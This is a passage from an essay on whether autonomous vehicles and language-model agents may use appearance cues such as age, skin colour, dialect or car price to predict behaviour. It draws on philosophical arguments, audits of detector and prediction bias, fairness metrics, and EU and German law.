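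Benjamin Eidelson, in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), connects the idea to autonomy. Someone judging another person must give reasonable weight to evidence of the choices that person has made, and must not belittle their ability to choose. If a driver has just let another car in, the AV shouldn't let the price of the driver's car outweigh that choice. An AV that meets this condition can still use appearance, but only within limits. The condition protects people least in the first half second, when the AV hasn't seen them make any choices and appearance has the most influence.

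Judith Jarvis Thomson gives a different reason to distrust group evidence in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In her example, a taxi weaves across the road at night and causes a woman to crash. The woman knows only that six of the ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab. Red Cab is probably responsible, yet it seems wrong for a court to make the company pay on that evidence. Thomson argues that the number of red taxis has no suitable causal connection with this accident. A witness's report of a red taxi would have one, because the taxi's colour would have caused the report. Likewise, at the junction, an intention to yield causes early braking but not the dents in the car.

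Her distinction allows some appearance cues. A pedestrian's apparent age can count, because being six years old helps to cause misjudgments about traffic. Skin colour can't, because having dark skin doesn't cause anyone to wait at a kerb. But an AV may not always need causal evidence, since Thomson was writing about legal liability and an AV that slows down isn't holding anyone responsible. Towns lower speed limits near schools for statistical reasons, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the children.

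### Beliefs and profiles

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong someone. On her view, a waiter who infers from a customer's race that they will tip badly wrongs the customer by believing this, even if statistics support the belief. Basu assumes that people have a moral claim on what others believe about them, and that a belief based on race violates this claim. Someone could accept both assumptions and still doubt that they apply to an autonomous vehicle, which stores a probability and may not believe anything.

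Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's argument in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (2020) fits a machine better. For Bolinger, accepting a conclusion means no longer allowing for the possibility that it is false. Bolinger objects to doing this when evidence about a group leaves that possibility open and a mistake would be seriously harmful. An AV that gives a driver a 55% chance of being courteous has not accepted that the driver is courteous. But when it pulls out, it treats the driver's yielding as settled, so it needs evidence strong enough to rule out that the driver won't yield. A high penalty for crashes leads to much the same requirement.

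Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser defend some profiling, though not police abuse, in *Racial Profiling* (2004). They consider police who use race as one factor in deciding whom to stop, and they assume that race correlates with certain crimes and that using it helps to prevent them. They argue that much of the harm people attribute to profiling comes from the racism around it, so ending the practice would remove less harm than people might expect.

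This defence doesn't apply well to crosswalks. If Black pedestrians stay at the kerb because drivers don't stop for them, the correlation reflects what drivers do. A fleet that copied those drivers would also add to the existing unfairness, and the same people would face it at crossing after crossing.

Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), argues that nobody can make decisions without generalising. A compulsory retirement age for airline pilots may be justified even though it excludes some who are still fit to fly. Schauer also warns that people tend to give race more weight than the statistics support, which can be a reason to exclude it even when it is informative. A machine could in principle give each cue the right weight, but one trained to imitate human drivers would also learn their mistakes.

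### A child, a cane, a hood and an expensive car

The child at the kerb is the hardest case for using behaviour only. Suppose that, among people standing still as a car approaches, 2% of adults and 8% of children step out, and that one person in ten at this kerb is a child. The AV would then assume these risks:

| Position | Adult | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Any useful cue | 2% | 8% |
| Behaviour only | 2.6% | 2.6% |
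| More care, never less | 2.6% | 8% |

An AV that uses only behaviour underestimates the child's risk by a factor of three. Under the rule of more care, the AV first decides how to act from behaviour alone, and appearance can then only make it more careful. Passengers lose a little time because the AV is slightly more cautious around adults than it needs to be, but a child whom it mistakes for an adult still gets the ordinary margin of 2.6%, instead of 2%. The rule can't help a child whom the AV fails to detect, and *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) found that detectors miss children more often than adults.

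In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" given the school and young pedestrians nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo said the car had slowed from 17 to 6 mph and a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph (The Washington Times, 2026). Judging the child's age could hardly have helped, since the child came from behind the SUV. The school, the time of day and the other children were apparent earlier, and a self-driving car can slow down for a school without classifying anyone.

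A car should also take more care around a person with a white cane. Head direction, a common cue to whether a pedestrian has seen the car, can be badly misleading if the person is blind. The cane is partly an explicit signal, because people carry it to inform others as well as to find their way. In a 1992 study by Harrell, which Goddard and colleagues cite, drivers yielded more often to pedestrians carrying a cane. Stopping may not be enough, however, because a blind pedestrian can't see that the car has stopped or read a display on its front.

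A hood narrows the wearer's view to the side, so an autonomous vehicle (AV) has good reason to leave more room for anyone wearing one. But an AV that used every cue might also classify a young man in a hood as a threat and drive off when he approached, taking more care of its passengers and less of him. The rule therefore has to protect the person whose appearance the AV is using, without endangering anyone else. Harassment of robotaxi passengers is a real problem, but when two men blocked a Waymo car in San Francisco, an AV could have recognised the threat from their actions. Even a harmless precaution could be insulting if the AV visibly kept its distance only from young men in hoods.

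The best evidence suggests that an AV can infer nothing useful from a car being expensive. If it relied on the older findings, it would wait for expensive cars and pull out more readily in front of cheap ones, giving people in cheap cars a smaller margin of safety because they seemed more likely to yield. Both the rule of more care and the rule of using only behaviour forbid this. At the left turn, the AV would have to check whether the old, dented car was braking, just as it would for a new one.

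## Unequal errors between groups, and what the law says

An AV that ignores people's appearance can still treat them unequally if it is worse at detecting some people or predicting their movements. For example, a camera system trained mostly on adults may overlook a child at the kerb, even if it doesn't classify anyone by age. That would unintentionally give children a smaller margin of safety.

To anticipate a pedestrian stepping into the road, an autonomous vehicle has to detect the person and then predict that they will cross. Suppose, with invented figures, that it detects 95% of adults and 80% of children. Among the detected pedestrians who are about to cross, it predicts the crossing for 90% of adults and 80% of children. It then fails to anticipate 14.5% of the adults who cross and 36% of the children. Most audits have measured only detection, where the right answer is easier to establish.

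### Whom detectors miss

Brandão reported in 2019 that the best 24 of 33 detectors all missed children more often than adults, 1.4 times as often on average. They also missed women slightly more often than men, but that difference wasn't significant. Only about 40 of the 589 people in the test were children, and the pictures were not taken from cars.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran a much larger test, with eight detectors and four sets of pictures from vehicles. These are the average miss rates, meaning the share of people the detectors failed to find:

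| Groups compared | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Adults and children | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Men and women | 20.3% | 21.5% |
| Men and women, at night | 33.2% | 36.6% |
| People with light and dark skin | 30.2% | 29.7% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, probably in part because children take up less of the picture and detectors are worse at finding small objects. By day there was almost no difference between men and women, but at night six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men.

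Readers may have seen a different result for skin tone. *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks* reports that two of these detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, were about 30% less likely to detect people with darker skin. That figure apparently comes from an earlier version of the study. In the later version, both detectors missed people with light skin slightly more often.

How unequal a detector looks depends on whether its miss rates are compared by difference or by ratio. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, a gap of 21.5 points and a ratio of about 5 to 1. PRNet missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children, a gap of 16.6 points and a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. PRNet is more equal by both measures, but Cascade R-CNN misses fewer than half as many children. The miss rate for the worst-served group is therefore a better guide to safety than the gap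 between groups.

Pedestrian detectors' error rates also vary with posture. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. On average, the detectors missed people seen from the side 3 percentage points more often than people facing the car, and 6 points more often than people facing away. Pedestrians crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. The detectors also missed people standing with their legs together, as many do at a kerb, 7 points more often than people who seemed to be walking. Hiding someone's hips, knees or ankles raised the miss rate by about 21 points, so a person partly hidden behind a parked car is especially easy to miss.

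All these audits tested detectors on single pictures, whereas an AV takes many pictures a second and often has laser sensors as well. If each miss were independent, a detector that missed 44% of children in each picture would miss a child in ten pictures running only about 0.03% of the time. The misses aren't independent, because a small or half-hidden child stays that way from one picture to the next, so the real figure is somewhere between 0.03% and 44%. These audits don't allow a closer estimate, and none of them tested a robotaxi company's complete system.

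### Errors in predicting movement

Audits of prediction are rarer. *Discovering and Understanding Algorithmic Biases in Autonomous Pedestrian Trajectory Predictions* (2022) found that two leading predictors were less accurate for children and older people than for other adults, and about equally accurate for men and women. Xu and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems for Promoting Pedestrian Safety*, give detailed figures for what appears to be the same work. The predictors used half a second of a pedestrian's movement to forecast the next second and a half.

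The largest gap was in recordings from Toronto, where one predictor's average squared error was 254% higher for children than for adults, meaning a typical error nearly twice as large. In recordings from Tokyo and from several other cities, another predictor's squared error was about 25% higher for children.

The evidence about children is thin, however. About 17 of the 1,835 pedestrians in the Toronto recordings (0.9%) were children, and many of the differences between children and adults were not significant. The gap for older people was significant in Toronto and Tokyo, but in the third set of recordings the predictors did better on older people than on other adults. Xu and Wang also measured errors on the image, so a group that walked closer to the camera could have larger errors for that reason alone.

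These models forecast positions, and a forecast can get the position wrong but the intention right. A direct audit of intention errors would compare how often a system wrongly expects children and adults to wait. A related test suggests that appearance can affect how a machine interprets movement. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) changed only the skin colour of synthetic figures and found that models sometimes classified the same action differently. The model with the highest overall accuracy did so most often. Outside traffic, *Mind the Gaps* (2025) found that a model predicting which place people would visit next was most accurate for White users and least accurate for Black users.

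### Which errors to make equal

Researchers define equal treatment in several ways. Statistical parity requires the same outcome equally often in each group, so an AV would have to brake for the same share of children and adults. This makes little sense if children step out more often. Equal opportunity compares only the people who are about to cross, and requires the same miss rate for each group. A stricter standard, often called equalised odds, also requires the same false-alarm rate, which is the share of people staying at the kerb whom the AV expected to cross.

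For person detectors, only the miss rate can be compared between groups, because a false alarm means the detector mistook an object, such as a post, for a person, and objects have no age or sex.

For predicted intentions, both rates matter, and they can conflict when the cues are less informative for one group. Suppose an AV sorts people into those who show strong signs of crossing, weak signs or none. Among adults who cross, 90% show strong signs and 8% weak ones, compared with 5% and 15% of adults who wait. Children are harder to read: 70% of those who cross show strong signs and 20% weak ones, compared with 5% and 25% of those who wait. The error rates then depend on which signs make the AV brake:

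| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, braking for strong signs only | 10% | 5% |
| Children, braking for strong signs only | 30% | 5% |
| Adults, braking for any sign | 2% | 20% |
| Children, braking for any sign | 10% | 30% |

If the AV brakes only for strong signs, the false-alarm rates are equal, but it misses three times as many children as adults. If it brakes for any sign from a child but only for strong signs from an adult, both miss rates are 10%. It then brakes needlessly for 30% of waiting children and 5% of waiting adults. No choice of signs makes both the miss rates and the false-alarm rates equal between the groups. To achieve that, engineers would have to find better cues for children or deliberately predict adults less well.

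Equalising the miss rates also requires the AV to recognise who is a child, so a rule against using appearance would keep the errors unequal. Braking for any sign from anyone lowers the miss rate for both groups without classifying them, although children still do worse and passengers have a slower journey. Unequal false alarms are easier to defend than unequal misses, because a false alarm usually causes a delay of seconds and a miss can kill someone.

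If one group steps out more often than another, an AV with equal miss and false-alarm rates for both will still give more reliable warnings for that group. At the kerb described earlier, 2% of adults and 8% of children step out. If the AV had a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5% for both, its warnings would be right 27% of the time for adults and 61% of the time for children. Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in 2017 for scores that predict reoffending. When the underlying rates differ between groups, an imperfect score can't equalise the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the reliability of its warnings all at once.

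### Language models that decide when to stop

Some researchers propose using language models to make driving decisions because the models have absorbed a lot of common sense from text, but they may also have absorbed human drivers' biases. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), using 3,157 written street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a personal detail, such as the pedestrian's sex, religion or disability, left everything else the same, and asked whether the car should stop.

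One small model, Qwen-3, chose to stop 92% of the time when the scene didn't mention the pedestrian's gender, 61% when the pedestrian was a woman and 10% when the pedestrian was "paralysed". The 10% figure may partly reflect confusion, since a paralysed person couldn't start to walk across a road. The other three models nearly always stopped. GPT-4o still showed some significant differences, such as between religions, but of only around half a percentage point.

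Yoldas and colleagues also tested models that read images. Each model first judged whether the pedestrian wanted to cross and needed the car to stop. If it answered yes, it then decided whether to stop and separately guessed the person's traits. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of the people it judged to have fair skin and none of those it judged to have dark skin. This is a racial gap, but the model also chose not to stop more than 90% of the time after judging that the car needed to, so it is unfit to drive near anyone. GPT-4o refused to guess people's traits, which protects against profiling but also prevented the researchers from comparing its decisions across groups.

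These were mostly small models judging single scenes, and no company is known to drive cars this way. On average, the models stopped more often when they had no personal details, so a filter that removed such details before the model decides might help. But if it removed all of them, the model wouldn't know that a pedestrian was a child.

### Dialects and names

When an agent deals with people only through text, the way they write can act as an appearance cue. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models sentences with the same meaning in standard American English and in African American English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that most of the models linked African American English to more negative traits than any survey of Americans' stereotypes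 had recorded since the 1930s. The same models were more favourable when the text stated a person's race. Training on human feedback had taught them to avoid open prejudice but had not removed their hidden prejudice.

Abdullah and Orji repeated the test on ten newer models, which judged people as possible tenants, neighbours or roommates. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both drew more negative adjectives than standard American English, while standard Nigerian English drew fewer. The effects were small, and replacing the dialect with a trivial difference, such as whether someone liked red or blue, changed the scores by almost as much. The study also measured associations between words rather than decisions about who got a flat.

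Some of the effect may come from the models misreading certain people, much as a detector does with children. African American English was more than three times as hard for the models to predict, word by word, as standard American English. For Pidgin speakers, the models raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet", which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) likewise found that all six models tested predicted standard English even after text in African American English.

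How an agent makes its judgments affects how biased they are. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had models rate pairs of tweets that had the same intent but were in different dialects. The gap between dialects grew when a model compared the two tweets side by side, as it might compare job applicants. Naming the dialect also widened the gap, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found. Training a model to give both versions the same score reduced some gaps when it rated tweets one at a time, but did so less reliably when it compared them.

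Dialect doesn't always count against the writer. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two models almost never refused requests phrased in African American or Singaporean English, but refused more often when a user said "I'm Black". The answers to dialect requests were also closer to a reference text, though more negative on subjects such as politics and religion.

Names can have a similar effect. In 2024, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko asked language models for advice about people whose names suggested a race and sex, such as how much to offer one of them for a used bicycle. The advice was least favorable to people with names associated with Black women. Adding a relevant number to the question largely removed the difference, just as the type of car hardly matters once the driver brakes.

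### What European law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict their behaviour, location or movements. Read literally, that includes a car predicting that a pedestrian will cross. But the data must relate to an identifiable person. A stored video of a face would normally qualify, while a moving shape in a laser scan that the car deletes seconds later might not.

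The regulation does not ban profiling itself. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. The preamble's examples are a refused credit application and online recruitment. Making a pedestrian wait four seconds is much less significant than these. Failing to brake is clearly significant enough, but it is odd to call that a decision about the person, and the article does not address such cases.

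The GDPR also restricts the use of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin or concern health. Age is not on that list. A manufacturer might therefore find it harder to justify software that recognises a white cane than software that recognises a child, although both would make the car drive more cautiously.

These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their position on the data-protection part on October 21, 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. They then had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and in mid-November *Digitaler Omnibus*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org,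 still described the GDPR changes as planned.

The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, bans three practices that resemble reading people from their appearance or behaviour:

| Banned practice | Where the ban stops |
|---|---|
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Age, sex and disability are not on the list |
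| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Streets are not covered, and there is an exception for medical and safety uses |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Stepping into the road or refusing to yield is not normally a crime |

The Act comes closest to this subject when it defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which can include the way a person moves. A system that predicts from a pedestrian's gait whether they will cross could fit this definition, but the preamble's examples are all emotions, such as anger and amusement.

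The Act's bans may not apply to AI in cars. Where AI is a safety component of a vehicle that needs official approval, only a few articles of the Act apply directly, and the bans are not among them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

In Germany, a government ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that a car in an unavoidable accident must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. A 2021 law made this binding for driverless cars by forbidding them to weigh personal characteristics when human lives are unavoidably at risk. Because the rule applies only when a crash is already certain, it doesn't forbid an AV to slow down earlier because a pedestrian looks about six. It also doesn't cover an AV that fails to slow down because it predicted the child would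 wait.

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that automated vehicles help correct existing inequalities in road safety, for instance by adapting their behaviour around vulnerable road users instead of expecting those people to adapt. This supports taking more care based on a person's appearance, but the advice isn't binding.

None of these texts specifies which cues an AV may use to predict whether someone will cross or yield, or limits how much more often it may misjudge one group than another. EU technical rules from 2022 require fully automated vehicles to anticipate what other road users might do, but don't specify acceptable cues. European law against racial discrimination covers goods and services, so it protects a robotaxi's passengers but probably not a pedestrian in front of it. These European laws don't apply to robotaxis in San Francisco or Phoenix.
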